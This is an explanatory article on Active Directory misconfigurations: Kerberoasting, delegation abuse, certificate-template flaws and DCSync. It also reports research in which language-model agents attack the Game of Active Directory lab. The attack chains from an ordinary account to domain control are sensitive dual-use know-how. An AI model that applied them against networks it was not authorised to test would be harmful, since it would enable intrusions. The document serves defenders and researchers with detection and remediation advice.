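# Language-model agents attacking Active Directory and enterprise domain misconfigurations

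## Active Directory and the agents tested against it

Active Directory is Microsoft's directory service. It stores records of an organisation's accounts, computers and permissions, and checks who may log in where. The Australian Signals Directorate, in guidance written with five partner agencies, says it is the most widely used system of its kind in enterprise networks worldwide and that attackers routinely target it. An intruder who controls it controls most of the network. Criminals, spies and hired testers have long tried to gain that control by hand, using specialised programs. Since 2023 researchers have also used language models for parts of this work, first on single machines and then on whole Windows networks.

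### Domains, forests and trusts

Microsoft defines a directory as a hierarchical structure that stores information about objects on a network. An object can be a person's account, a laptop, a server, a printer or a group of accounts. Each object has attributes, such as a name or a phone number, and an access-control list that specifies which accounts may read, change or take over the object. Large organisations have thousands of these objects, and few administrators have looked at the permissions between them as a whole.

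A domain is one administrative unit of the directory. Its accounts and computers share a database and a password policy, and its domain administrators have full control over every object in it. Servers called domain controllers store the database and answer login requests. Organisations usually run several per domain. Each holds a copy of the database and soon passes any change, such as an altered account, on to the others.

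A forest is a group of domains that share a schema (the rules for what kinds of object may exist) and trust each other. When one domain trusts another, it accepts logins that the other has checked. Trusts inside a forest are two-way and transitive (if A trusts B and B trusts C, then A trusts C), so an account from any domain can prove its identity in any other. Administrators can also set up a trust between two separate forests. Microsoft's *How trust relationships work for forests in Active Directory* explains that this kind of trust can be one-way and does not extend to a third forest. Even with a trust in place, an account can open a file only if the file's access-control list allows it.

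The security boundary in Active Directory is the forest, not the domain. An administrator's rights formally stop at the edge of their domain, but according to Microsoft's *What Are Domains and Forests?*, a malicious domain administrator can use nonstandard tools to gain full access to any other domain in the forest. A neglected domain in a small subsidiary can therefore expose a head office in the same forest.

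### Why control of a domain ends the contest

An intruder with domain control holds rights equal to a domain administrator's and so can act as any account in the domain. If an intruder takes over only one server, the other computers in the domain can still be trustworthy. But Microsoft's *Planning for Compromise* states that nobody can restore a compromised directory to a fully trustworthy state without a known good backup or a record of every change the intruder made.

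A domain controller can read and write anything in the directory database. An intruder who controls one can create accounts, alter permissions and leave ways back in, and other machines will accept the changes as genuine. Email, file servers and business applications all rely on the directory to identify users. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that the access often extends to cloud services, and that removing a determined intruder may require anything from resetting every password to rebuilding the directory. Microsoft says an intruder with this access can do irreparable damage in minutes or hours.

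Testers treat domain control as the end point of an attack because the defender then has to recover the network, as it is too late to protect it. The intruder may not yet have stolen or encrypted anything, and domain control does not extend to everything, most importantly backups that the directory does not govern.

Writing for Microsoft's incident-response team, matthewzorich (2023) reported in *Total Identity Compromise* that intruders had taken full control of Active Directory in most of the team's engagements. Organisations call in such a team for serious incidents, so this proportion doesn't describe intrusions in general. The more useful finding is that the intruders often started from an ordinary user's account with no special rights.

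### An ordinary login

Windows networks mainly use Kerberos, a protocol that verifies identity with encrypted, time-limited tokens called tickets. Suppose an employee logs in to a workstation and opens a document on a file server.

1. The employee types a password. The workstation turns it into a cryptographic key, encrypts the current time with that key and sends the result to a domain controller. The domain controller has the same key on file. If it can decrypt the message and finds a recent time inside, the sender must hold the key. The password itself never crosses the network.
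2. The domain controller returns a first ticket, called a ticket-granting ticket, along with a temporary session key. It encrypts this ticket under a key that only domain controllers hold, so the workstation can carry the ticket but cannot read or alter it.
3. To reach the file server, the workstation sends the first ticket back and asks for a second one, the service ticket. The domain controller writes the employee's identity and group memberships into the service ticket and encrypts it under the file server's own key.
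4. The workstation presents the service ticket to the file server, with a fresh timestamp encrypted under another session key as evidence that the ticket is not a stolen copy. The file server decrypts the ticket, reads the employee's groups, compares them with the document's access-control list and grants or refuses access.

Microsoft's *How the Kerberos Version 5 Authentication Protocol Works* describes this sequence for Windows Server 2003. The encryption methods have changed since then, but the steps have not. Tickets last ten hours by default, and the employee does not have to retype the password for each new server.

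A domain controller issues service tickets to any account that requests them, because each service decides who may use it. An account proves its identity with its key, so anyone who holds that key can pass as the account. Anyone who holds the domain controllers' ticket key can forge a first ticket in any name.

### Why a stolen hash can stand in for a password

Windows stores a hash of the password instead of the password itself. Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions About Passwords* describes a hash as the output of a mathematical function that runs in one direction only. In a Windows domain, the workstation hashes the password and uses the result as its secret, so a thief who has the hash can authenticate without knowing the password. Microsoft's Kerberos documentation acknowledges that the stored key "could be just as useful to an intruder" as the password. A thief who steals a hash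 from a typical website still has to work out the password, because the website asks for the password and does the hashing itself.

The hash is also enough to authenticate with NTLM, an older protocol for clients that do not use Kerberos. The server sends a challenge, the client uses the hash to compute a response, and a domain controller checks it. None of these steps requires the password itself. CrowdStrike's *What is a pass-the-hash attack?* adds that NTLM hashes are unsalted, meaning that Windows does not add random text to the password before hashing it. Two accounts with the same password therefore have the same hash, and a hash taken from one machine may give an attacker access to every machine where somebody reused the password.

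Hashes are also stored outside the domain controller. While a person is logged in, Windows keeps their hash in memory so it can renew tickets without interrupting the session. An intruder with administrative rights on the machine may be able to extract it. If a domain administrator has logged in to fix somebody's laptop, that laptop can hold credentials that work across the whole domain. A list of who has logged in where is therefore very useful to an attacker.

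An intruder can also try to recover the password by hashing one guess after another and comparing the results. Success depends almost entirely on the password, because this method will find a dictionary word with a year on the end but not a long random string.

### Misconfigurations and software bugs

A software bug is a mistake that makes a program do something its makers did not intend. Once the vendor issues a patch, organisations that install it are safe from that bug. Attacks that exploit bugs can be easy to detect, since a failed attempt may crash the program.

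A misconfiguration is a setting that exposes more than the organisation intended. Suppose an administrator lets the help desk reset passwords for everyone in one branch of the directory, and a senior administrator's account is in that branch. Anyone who takes over a help-desk account can then take over the senior one. Every component has worked as designed, so there is nothing for Microsoft to patch. As matthewzorich put it, an organisation can weaken its directory without any operational impact on its users, and the routes to domain control form through routine work. Somebody makes a change for a test, or to get an application running, and never reverses it.

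Abuse of such a setting can also look ordinary. In guidance quoted by The Stack, the agencies write that compromises are hard to detect because many of them "exploit legitimate functionality". A ticket request from an intruder produces the same kind of log entry as one from an employee. The agencies also point out that every Active Directory user has enough permission to find and exploit weaknesses, and that intruders sometimes understand a directory better than its owners do.

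An attacker in a misconfigured domain rarely needs to discover a new flaw in Windows. The attacker mostly collects and reads facts about accounts, permissions and sessions to find which ones combine into an attack path, and a language model could plausibly do this work.

### Agents and assumed-breach tests

A language model only produces text, so an agent combines it with a program, called the harness, that can run commands. The harness gives the model a goal and instructions. The model writes a command, the harness runs it on a real machine and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. This loop continues until the model reaches the goal or the time or money runs out.

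Andreas Happe, a researcher at TU Wien, recounts the early attempts in netidee's *How We Got Here?* (2026). In 2023 his group connected GPT-3.5 to a single Linux machine and let it try to gain full control. It sometimes succeeded, but it also kept trying one approach long after most human testers would have moved on. A later version had the model periodically summarise the state of the attack, which helped keep it on course. In PentestGPT, another project of that period, the model proposed commands, and a human operator ran them and could correct mistakes. Whether a person was involved in this way matters when interpreting any claim that a model "hacked" something.

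In *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?*, Happe and Cito (2025) tested language-model agents against Active Directory using a harness called cochise, in which one model plans and another carries out the tasks. They ran an assumed-breach test, which starts with the attacker already inside the network, with or without an ordinary account. Professional testers use the same format because they expect somebody to get in eventually and think a client's money is better spent on finding out what an attacker can do once inside.

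The agent in this test had full control of a Linux machine on the target network. It also received the range of addresses it could attack and a list of possible usernames, like one an attacker might compile from public sources, but no password. The instructions prohibited attacking the machines that managed the experiment and guessing passwords against live accounts, where real intruders risk detection and lockouts. They allowed guessing offline against captured hashes. Happe and Cito also ruled out large automated vulnerability scanners, partly because the agent had once installed one that would have needed hours just to update itself.

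Assumed-breach tests leave out how an attacker first gets in, for example through a fraudulent email or a flaw in a public website. Success in such a test is evidence of what an agent can do from a foothold, but not that it could have gained that foothold itself.

### Game of Active Directory

The network in that test was Game of Active Directory (GOAD), a free practice lab that comes up repeatedly in this field. Its creator, who publishes as Mayfly277, built it so that human testers could rehearse common attacks. Three of its five Windows servers are domain controllers, each for a different domain, and the other two run web and database services. Scripts imitate users at work, which allows attacks that depend on catching a login as it happens.

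Published descriptions of Game of Active Directory disagree about its layout. Happe and Cito describe one forest with three domains. The project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *game of active directory*, gives two forests, as does OWASP's *Game of Active Directory* listing. The README is the better source. Mayfly277's *Game Of Active Directory v2* describes a parent domain with a child domain, plus a separate forest for practising attacks between forests. An agent that takes over all three domains has therefore crossed a real security boundary, which it would not have done in a single forest.

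The planted flaws include reused passwords, a password written into an account's description, excessive permissions, unsafe delegation (a setting that lets one service access another on a user's behalf) and badly configured certificate services. The creator's list also includes some software bugs that Microsoft patched years ago, such as Zerologon and PrintNightmare. An agent can therefore capture a GOAD domain without exploiting a misconfiguration, so one has to check which route it took.

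Happe likens GOAD to the network of a typical small or medium-sized company, but Orange Cyberdefense's *GOAD* documentation calls the lab "extremely vulnerable" and "too easy due to the number of vulns" to be a proper challenge. Both descriptions seem fair, since the servers and protocols are real but few companies are likely to have so many flaws across five machines. Success in GOAD is therefore a fairly low bar, and an agent that gets nowhere there would probably also fail in a better-kept network.

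The solutions are also public. Mayfly277 has published a walkthrough in more than ten parts, which may be in the training data of any model trained on the web. Happe and Cito checked their logs for signs of this, such as a model using a lab password before finding it, and saw none. This is some evidence that the two OpenAI models they tested, both from 2024, did not rely on the walkthrough, but it does not apply to later models. The check would also miss subtler advantages, such as a learned tendency to try the right kind of flaw first.

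People hold three views of these agents. Some think they add little, because ordinary attack scripts and graph tools such as BloodHound, which maps the permissions in a domain, already did the job. Others think agents can carry out individual steps but stall on the way to domain control unless a person directs them. A third group thinks the newest models can go from a foothold to control of a domain without human help.

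## How four kinds of misconfiguration lead to control of a domain

An agent usually follows an attack path that administrators created by accident. Much of that path relies on misconfigurations in four features of Active Directory: access-control lists, service accounts, delegation and certificate services.

### Access-control lists

Access-control lists let an organisation delegate administrative work without creating more domain administrators. Each entry in an object's list can give a named account or group a specific right over that object. For example, a help desk can be allowed to reset passwords, a personnel system to update phone numbers, and a team leader to manage the membership of the team's group.

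Some rights that look narrow amount to control of the object. The right to reset an account's password is one example. Changing your own password requires the old one, but resetting someone else's does not, so an intruder with this right can set a new password and log in as the account's owner. The owner's old password then stops working, which makes the attack fairly easy to notice.

The right to edit a group gives an intruder control less directly. Organisations grant most permissions to groups, so the intruder can add an account they already hold to the group, log in again and receive tickets that carry the group's rights. Groups can also belong to other groups. If a printer-support group belongs to a group that manages servers, anyone who can join printer support can also get the rights over the servers.

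An intruder who can rewrite an object's permissions can add an entry that gives them full control, then reset the password if the object is an account or edit the membership if it is a group. The right to take ownership is enough too, because an object's owner can rewrite its permissions.

A general right to write attributes gives an intruder different options depending on the object. On a user's account, the intruder can add a service name, which exposes the account to Kerberoasting. On a computer's account, they can change which other accounts may impersonate users to that computer. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) identifies full control, the right to rewrite permissions and this general write right as the dangerous permissions on directory objects.

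Administrators grant too much access partly because precise permission entries take effort to write. Active Directory can limit an entry to one attribute, but full control is quicker to set up and never causes an error about missing permissions. The security company Semperis describes a group called Enterprise Key Admins that needed to read and write only one attribute, which stores login keys. Its entry instead gave it full control of the domain and every object in it. Nobody would have noticed in daily use, since the group could do its job.

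*Certified Pre-Owned* (Schroeder and Christensen, 2021) reports a similar mistake in several networks, where the group that contains every computer in the domain had full control of a certificate template or could rewrite its permissions. This is close to giving every user the same rights, because an ordinary user can by default add up to ten computers to a domain, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, and whoever creates a computer account can set its password and log in as that computer.

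Domain controllers can log password resets and changes to accounts. An intruder's changes are hard to tell from the help desk's, so it often helps to check who made them. The agencies' guidance also describes a pattern worth watching for, in which a service name appears on a user's account and disappears soon afterwards.

An administrator fixes this kind of misconfiguration by deleting or narrowing the entry. In its example, Semperis replaces full control with read and write access to the one attribute. The agencies advise giving the group of all computers no write access to any object and preventing ordinary users from adding computers. They also recommend dividing the network into tiers. Tier 0 contains the domain controllers, certificate servers, backup servers and the accounts that administer them. Only Tier 0 accounts may manage anything in Tier 0, so a help-desk account has no rights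 over a domain administrator's account.

Deleting the entries is simple, but it may stop something from working. Somebody first has to trace each entry to the team that requested it or the application it was added for, which is slow.

### Kerberoasting

A database or web application that serves users across a domain needs its own account. That account has a service principal name, a label that clients use to find the service. Any employee can obtain a ticket for the database, even without permission to use it.

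The domain controller encrypts the ticket with a key derived from the service account's password. In Kerberoasting, an intruder guesses passwords, derives a key from each guess, and tries to decrypt the ticket with it. If the decryption works, the guess was right and the intruder can log in as that account.

This does not work in practice against a service that runs under a computer's own account, because Windows gives each computer a long random password and by default changes it every 30 days. It can work when an administrator has created an ordinary user account for the service and made up a password. Administrators sometimes have little choice, because some software may not fully work with machine-managed accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate gives services on non-Windows systems and Microsoft's own System Center Configuration Manager as examples. Administrators then tend to leave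 the password unchanged, because updating it in one place but not another would interrupt the service.

Service accounts also tend to have more rights than they need, because granting extra rights is an easy way to make an installation succeed. Some belong to the Domain Admins group, and an intruder who guesses the password of such an account controls the domain in one step.

Both criminal and state groups use the technique. MITRE ATT&CK's *Steal or Forge Kerberos Tickets* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists both FIN7, a criminal group, and APT29, the Russian state group behind the SolarWinds intrusions.

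The domain controller logs the request for a ticket, but the intruder guesses the password on their own hardware, which causes no failed logins or account lockouts. Defenders therefore have to detect the attack from the request. An intruder may ask for tickets to many services within a short time, or for tickets with older encryption that few clients still need. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detect Kerberoasting Attempts (T1558.003)* (2025) also recommends comparing requests with the services each account normally uses. Defenders can also set up a decoy service account that no application uses, so that any request for a ticket to it is suspicious.

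A related attack, which the agencies call AS-REP roasting, needs no service name. It targets accounts set to skip the first proof of identity in a Kerberos login, usually to support old software. Anyone can ask a domain controller for a login reply for such an account and test password guesses against the reply. The attack offers intruders fewer openings because Windows requires the proof by default, and administrators can prevent it by requiring the proof for every account.

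The best fix for Kerberoasting is a group managed service account. Windows gives it a 120-character password and changes it automatically, so nobody has to know it. Where such an account can't be used, the agencies recommend a unique, unpredictable password of at least 30 characters, while MITRE ATT&CK suggests 25 or more. Both also recommend giving service accounts as few rights as possible, which limits the damage if somebody guesses a password.

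### How long offline guessing takes

If an administrator picks a password of eight random characters from the 26 lower-case letters, 26 capitals and ten digits, there are 62^8, or about 2.2 × 10^14, possible passwords. An intruder who tests a billion guesses a second can try them all in about 2.5 days, and on average finds the right one in half that time. At a million guesses a second, the full search takes about seven years.

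The ticket's encryption type largely determines how fast an intruder can guess the password. With RC4, an old cipher, the key is the unsalted hash of the password, which a computer can calculate very quickly. With AES, the modern standard, Kerberos mixes in text specific to the account and repeats its hashing thousands of times. Each guess then takes far more computation, and the intruder cannot reuse that work against another account. A billion and a million are round numbers that illustrate the gap, and real speeds depend on the hardware.

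Length matters even more, since every extra character multiplies the search by 62.

| Random password | Possibilities | At a billion guesses a second | At a million guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 characters | 2.2 × 10^14 | 2.5 days | 7 years |
| 10 characters | 8.4 × 10^17 | 27 years | 27,000 years |
| 30 characters | 5.9 × 10^53 | about 2 × 10^37 years | about 2 × 10^40 years |

All of this assumes a random password. People prefer words, names and years, so intruders try those first. Trying the billion most likely passwords takes one second at the higher speed and about 17 minutes at the lower one. AES can protect a short random password, but it does very little for a company name followed by a year. The stronger cipher also does not deter every attacker, since MITRE ATT&CK records that the criminal group Wizard Spider collected AES-encrypted material when Kerberoasting.

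Machine-managed passwords remove the problem because they have 120 random characters, too many to guess at any speed, whichever cipher the ticket uses. They also change automatically, so a password is useless if an intruder recovers it after the next change.

### Microsoft's retirement of RC4

Windows kept RC4 for many years so that old devices could still log in. Before 2026, domain controllers allowed RC4 by default for service accounts that had no encryption setting of their own. In December 2025, Microsoft's *Beyond RC4 for Windows authentication* announced that this default would change by mid-2026.

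The change came in three stages, which Microsoft's *How to manage Kerberos KDC usage of RC4 for service account ticket* (2026) sets out:

1. Updates from 13 January 2026 added warnings to the domain controllers' logs about connections that would break. They did not fix the weakness by default.
2. Updates from 14 April 2026 made domain controllers assume AES for accounts without a setting. Administrators could still go back to warnings only.
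3. Updates from July 2026 removed that way back. In a notice of 14 July, Microsoft's *MC1427604* (2026), the company describes enforcement as the only behaviour it still supports.

The last stage on the published timetable was in July, so in late 2026 an up-to-date domain controller no longer issues RC4 tickets for a service account just because nobody configured the account. This change covers the accounts that administrators are most likely to have forgotten.

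*What is going on with RC4 in Kerberos?* (WillAftring, 2026), published by Microsoft in January, said the company had no plans to remove RC4 from Windows, though. The title of Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Is Finally Killing RC4* (2025) therefore overstates Microsoft's plans. Domain controllers still allow RC4 where it is explicitly enabled, either for one account or for the whole domain. Microsoft warns that the domain-wide setting leaves every account exposed, and domain controllers log a warning about it each time the login service starts.

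Some organisations will keep such exceptions for a while. An old service account may have no AES key until somebody resets its password, and non-Windows devices may store only an RC4 key. One administrator, commenting under WillAftring's post, described thousands of stored RC4 keys on Linux machines and expected the clean-up to last into the autumn or winter of 2026.

The new default mostly increases the computation an attacker needs for each password guess. Any user can still request a ticket for any service, and attackers can still crack a weak password quickly. An organisation that has installed the July updates but still uses decade-old passwords for its service accounts remains vulnerable to Kerberoasting.

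### Delegation

Delegation exists because applications often have several layers. When an employee opens a web page, the web server has to fetch the employee's records from a database. If the web server used only its own account, every employee's request would reach the database under that same account. Delegation lets the web server connect to the database as the employee, so the database can apply the employee's permissions.

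The oldest form, unconstrained delegation, lets a server impersonate a user to any service. When the user connects, the server receives a copy of the user's ticket-granting ticket and keeps it in memory. Administrators like it because they do not have to list the permitted services.

An intruder with administrative rights on such a server can take the tickets of everyone who has connected to it. A single connection by a domain administrator is enough to give the intruder control of the domain. The intruder does not always have to wait for one, and can sometimes use the Print Spooler, the Windows printing service, to make a domain controller connect to another machine. If that machine has unconstrained delegation, the connection leaves the domain controller's own ticket there.

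The Australian Signals Directorate tells defenders to watch these servers for users who do not normally log in to them, for logins at odd hours and for programs that read the memory that holds tickets. Early detection matters because the stolen tickets are genuine, and the agency warns that the next stage is harder to detect once an intruder has them.

Administrators close this security hole by turning off unconstrained delegation. They should also mark privileged accounts as "sensitive and cannot be delegated" or put them in the Protected Users group. Either step stops servers from receiving copies of those accounts' tickets. The agencies also recommend disabling the Print Spooler on domain controllers.

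Constrained delegation limits the front-end server to services that an administrator lists on its account. A web server with only the database on its list, for example, can act for users only towards the database. An intruder who takes over the server can still abuse every listed service. The harm depends partly on whether the account allows a variant meant for users who logged in without Kerberos, such as through a web form. This variant lets the server request a ticket in a user's name without showing that the user ever logged in with Kerberos. Whoever controls the server can then appear before the listed services as almost any user, including an administrator. If one of those services runs on a domain controller, the front-end server needs the same protection as the domain controller.

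The usual mistake is adding a service to the list carelessly. An application needs to look something up in the directory, so somebody adds a service on a domain controller without thinking of the web server as a Tier 0 machine. A sign of abuse is a server acting for users who have no reason to use it. Administrators can shorten the list, choose the variant that requires a Kerberos login, and exempt privileged accounts as they would for unconstrained delegation.

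Resource-based delegation instead stores the list on the database server's own account, where it names the accounts that may connect to the server on behalf of users. This lets the people who run the database decide whom to trust without asking a domain administrator. But it also lets an intruder who can write to a computer's account take over that computer. The intruder adds an account they control to the computer's list, then uses it to connect to the computer as an administrator.

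The intruder needs an account that can run services, and can often get one by adding a computer to the domain, which by default each user may do up to ten times. Signs of the abuse include a new computer account created by a user who does not normally add machines, followed by a change to another computer's delegation list. Domain controllers record this change only if the organisation has switched on the relevant auditing.

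The agencies recommend replacing unconstrained delegation with resource-based delegation. This is good advice because servers no longer collect reusable tickets from everyone who connects. But it also makes the access-control lists on computer accounts part of the login system. Organisations that switch should also check who can write to those accounts, and stop ordinary users from adding computers to the domain by setting their quota to zero.

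### Certificate services

Active Directory's certificate services issue digital certificates for encrypting files, signing documents and identifying web servers. Some certificates also let their holder log in to the domain, as a smart card does. Windows does not install the component by default, but Schroeder and Christensen found it widely deployed. They wrote that nearly every installation they had examined for routes to higher privileges was vulnerable. Their sample dates from 2021 and covers only networks they had reason to inspect, so it cannot show how common the problem is across all companies today.

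A certificate connects an identity to a pair of cryptographic keys. To obtain one, a user's computer creates the keys and sends a request to the certificate server, naming a template. A template is a directory object that defines who may request a certificate, what it can be used for, how long it lasts and where the name in it comes from. The server checks the requester's permissions against the template, then signs the certificate.

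The last of those settings, the source of the name, causes the best-known flaw. The server normally takes the name from the requester's directory record, but a template can let the requester supply one instead. Web servers need this because a single server may answer to several addresses, and device-management systems need it because they request certificates for other machines. The setting is reasonable for a certificate that only identifies a website.

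A certificate template that lets requesters choose the name on the certificate becomes dangerous when it also permits domain logins. An ordinary employee can request a certificate in a domain administrator's name and log in as that administrator. Schroeder and Christensen call this ESC1 and list the conditions it requires: the server and the template both accept requests from ordinary users, no manager has to approve the request, nobody else has to sign it, the certificate works for logins, and the requester can choose the name. Each condition has legitimate uses, so an administrator who copies a template and adjusts it for another purpose can create the whole combination without seeing any setting that looks alarming.

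Unlike a stolen password, a certificate still works after the user changes their password, until the certificate expires or somebody revokes it. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, incident responders do not always revoke certificates, even after discovering the intrusion.

*Certified Pre-Owned* gave eight such flaws a number each. The numbers are labels and do not rank the flaws by severity.

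| Class | The flaw |
|---|---|
| ESC1 | A template for login certificates lets the requester name another account |
| ESC2 | A template issues certificates that are valid for any purpose |
| ESC3 | A template lets its holder request certificates on behalf of other users |
| ESC4 | The wrong accounts can edit a template |
| ESC5 | The wrong accounts control a related object, such as the certificate server's computer account |
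| ESC6 | A server-wide flag lets requesters add names under every template |
| ESC7 | The wrong accounts can administer the certificate server or approve requests |
| ESC8 | The server's web pages accept a login that an intruder has relayed from another machine |

Several classes repeat the earlier misconfigurations in certificate services. ESC4 is an access-control flaw that lets an intruder edit a safe template and give it the settings of ESC1. Schroeder and Christensen mention resource-based delegation as one way to take over the certificate server in ESC5. ESC6 involves a flag that they suspect many administrators switch on for convenience, without understanding the consequences. They quote a description of the flag as a setting that "just makes it work".

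The list has grown since SpecterOps published the original paper in 2021. The company's *Certify 2.0* (2025) counts eight more techniques in about four years, and SpecterOps now documents classes up to ESC16. An organisation that fixed everything in the 2021 paper may therefore still have a vulnerable configuration.

Certificate abuse leaves good evidence if logging is set up to capture it. The certificate server can log each request and each certificate it issues, but it does not audit these events by default. A login certificate whose requester differs from the user it names is a strong sign of ESC1. Domain controllers also log when somebody uses a certificate to log in.

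Administrators can close ESC1 by breaking any of its conditions. The cleanest fix is to stop requesters from supplying names in templates that permit logins. If a business process requires requesters to supply names, administrators can require a manager's approval for each request or restrict the template to a few trusted accounts. The certificate server belongs in Tier 0 because an intruder who steals its signing key can forge certificates for any user. The agencies recommend keeping that key in a hardware security module, a device from which nobody can copy it.

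### Stricter certificate mapping

When somebody logs in with a certificate, the domain controller has to match the certificate to an account. For a long time it could do this using a name in the certificate, which is a weak basis because administrators can change and reuse names. Microsoft's *KB5014754* describes how intruders could pass as another account by exploiting clashes between different kinds of account name, or computer names that differed only by a dollar sign at the end.

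In May 2022 Microsoft introduced a stricter check. Certificate servers began to add the account's security identifier, a number that Windows never reuses, to certificates whose names come from the directory. Domain controllers compare that identifier with the account's own. They also accept a manual link between a certificate and an account if it uses something like a serial number instead of a name or email address.

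Microsoft planned to enforce the check fully in 2023 but postponed enforcement to February 2025. From that month's update, domain controllers rejected certificates without a strong link unless an administrator had chosen the older behaviour. The update of 9 September 2025 removed that option, so in late 2026 any domain controller with current updates normally enforces strict mapping. Microsoft keeps an exception for government certificate systems that guarantee their names in other ways, and advises everyone else against using it.

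Strict mapping is most effective against attacks in which the certificate's name and identifier belong to different accounts. For example, the flag behind ESC6 can let an employee add an administrator's name to an ordinary certificate. The certificate server still adds the employee's identifier, so the domain controller refuses the login and logs the mismatch.

ESC1 is harder to fix. Richard Hicks' *Certificate-Based Authentication Changes and Always On VPN* (2022) pointed out that certificate servers do not add the identifier automatically when the requester supplies the name, so at the time device-management systems such as Microsoft's Intune could not work under full enforcement. Microsoft has since published instructions for strong mapping with Intune. But if a template lets the requester supply the identity details, a check on those details is only as trustworthy as the requester, so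 organisations still have to repair the template.

Administrators can also undo the protection by configuring a certificate server to leave the identifier out, either for one template or for all of them. Some of the newer ESC classes cover these settings. Certificate servers from other vendors may not add the identifier at all.

### Replication rights and the end of the chain

An intruder rarely gets from an ordinary account to domain control in one step. Dos Santos estimates that full compromise of a forest typically takes three to seven techniques in sequence. He gives this range as background, without a count of real cases, so it is best read as a practitioner's rule of thumb. In the sequences he describes, each technique produces a credential, a right or a ticket that the next one needs.

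A made-up example shows how the misconfigurations combine:

1. An intruder with an ordinary account requests a ticket for a backup service and guesses the password offline. They now have a credential.
2. The backup account can write to the account of a file server. The intruder uses that right to set up resource-based delegation and obtains a ticket that makes them an administrator on the file server.
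3. A member of the directory team is logged in to the file server. Their hash is in its memory, which gives the intruder another credential.
4. The directory team can rewrite the permissions of the domain's top-level object. The intruder grants an account they hold the right to replicate the directory.
5. The intruder requests the password hashes of every account in the domain.

No single administrator would have seen this path, because the person who set the backup password did not control the file server's permissions, and the file server's owner did not control the domain's. An intruder or agent has to keep track of everything it has gained and notice when an earlier finding becomes useful. For example, it may learn in the first hour that the directory team can rewrite permissions, but it can't use this until it gains one of that team's accounts in the third step.

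The last step in the example is called DCSync. Domain controllers have to share changes, so each can request directory data, including password hashes, from another. Active Directory grants these requests based on the requester's permissions and does not require the requester to be a domain controller. According to Tenable's *DCSync*, an account needs two replication rights to obtain secrets and can hold them directly or through nested groups. By default, domain controllers and the main administrator groups have both rights. Administrators sometimes grant them to other accounts, such as one used by a program that synchronises the directory with another system.

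Replication rights usually end the chain because the intruder spends every earlier step looking for one more credential, and replication supplies all of them. The intruder can log in with the hashes, without guessing any passwords. MITRE ATT&CK's *OS Credential Dumping* (2020) notes that the copied data can include the hash of KRBTGT, the account that holds the domain controllers' ticket key, so the intruder can also forge tickets. The catalogue lists APT29 and the criminal groups Scattered Spider and LAPSUS$ among those that have used the technique.

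Other routes often lead to DCSync too. A domain controller's account has replication rights, so an intruder can run DCSync with a ticket that a domain controller has left on a server with unconstrained delegation. A certificate in the name of a domain administrator also makes DCSync possible. An intruder who finds an unprotected backup of a domain controller does not need replication, because the backup contains the same database.

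The damage outlasts the intrusion. An organisation has to reset every password, and KRBTGT's twice, because domain controllers store both its current password and the previous one. The database also holds backup keys that protect users' stored secrets, and these can't be reset. If an attacker steals them, Microsoft's only supported remedy is to build a new domain and move everyone into it.

DCSync leaves a distinctive trace because domain controllers routinely replicate with each other, while ordinary user accounts and workstations have no reason to take part. A domain controller that audits access to directory objects logs the request and the account that made it, so defenders can look for any requester that is not a domain controller or an approved synchronisation service. This is a clearer signal than a request for a service ticket, but the intruder may already have the hashes by the time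 the entry appears in the log.

Organisations cannot remove replication rights altogether, because the directory would stop working. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping the number of accounts that hold them as small as possible, reviewing those accounts every 12 months, and preventing them from logging in to ordinary workstations and internet-facing servers. It also advises against giving the rights to any user account with a service name. An attacker could gain the replication rights of such an account just by requesting a ticket and guessing the account's password.

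## The view that graph tools and scripted attacks already do the job

Sceptics of language-model agents point out that ordinary software already finds attack paths. The free program BloodHound has done so since 2016, scripts can follow the paths it finds, and at least one commercial product does both without a human operator.

### How BloodHound turns a domain into a graph

Robbins, Vazarkar and Schroeder (2016) gave a simple example in *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, the conference talk that introduced BloodHound. If Bob is an administrator on Steve's computer, and Steve is an administrator on Mary's, then Bob is in effect an administrator on Mary's computer too, though probably nobody meant him to be.

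Testers used to look for these chains by hand. In SpecterOps' *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1* (2026), a podcast with BloodHound's three creators, Will Schroeder remembers spending days or weeks putting together chains of eight or ten hops. Andy Robbins remembers sitting in a closet at a client's office on day 14 of one of these searches. He described the problem to a friend, who told him it was introductory graph theory.

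A graph is a set of points (nodes) joined by arrows (edges). BloodHound makes a node of every account, group and computer, and draws an edge from one node to another if control of the first gives control of the second. The first version had three kinds of edge: who belongs to which group, who administers which computer, and who is logged in where. An attack path is a route along these edges. Robbins's prototype found the shortest route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a textbook method from the 1950s, and BloodHound ran the search in a graph database.

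BloodHound's creators later added the rights on access-control lists, which took them at least a year. SpecterOps (2025) lists certificate services, relayed logins and Microsoft's cloud directory among the other additions. BloodHound also detects some combinations of rights. For example, DCSync requires two replication rights. Neither gives control of a domain alone, so the path search ignores them as separate rights. According to SpecterOps, the program adds a single DCSync edge when the two combine.

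In the early years, any ordinary account could collect nearly all of this information. Rohan Vazarkar, the third creator, describes running the collection for about two hours and then knowing which four machines he had to touch. Microsoft has since restricted who can list the sessions on a computer, so an intruder with an ordinary account now gets a less complete map. The collection also leaves a clear trace, because one machine contacts many others in a short time.

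Robbins (2017) said in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack* that BloodHound found in seconds what used to take days or weeks to find. Some testers told its creators, half joking, that it had automated most of a tester's job.

### Earlier attack graphs

The idea is much older than BloodHound. Swiler and Phillips (1998) designed a system at Sandia National Laboratories, described in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, that combined a library of known attack steps, a description of the network and a profile of the attacker's skills. In its graphs, each node was a stage of an attack, and each edge had a cost or a probability of success. Testers still drew most attack graphs by hand. *Automated Generation and Analysis of Attack Graphs*, by Sheyner and colleagues, called this impractical for graphs larger than about a hundred nodes and presented a way to generate them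 automatically.

BloodHound's closest forerunner is *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009), from Microsoft. It studied "identity snowball attacks", in which an intruder takes over a machine, uses the accounts logged in there to take over more machines, and repeats. Its graph had machines, accounts and groups as nodes, and edges for logins, group memberships and administrative rights.

Heat-ray was tested on the configuration of an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. The system proposed a few configuration changes at a time and learned from which ones an administrator accepted. The accepted changes cut by 96% the number of machines from which an intruder could launch a large-scale attack. Heat-ray found attack paths with ordinary graph search and used machine learning only to estimate which changes people would tolerate.

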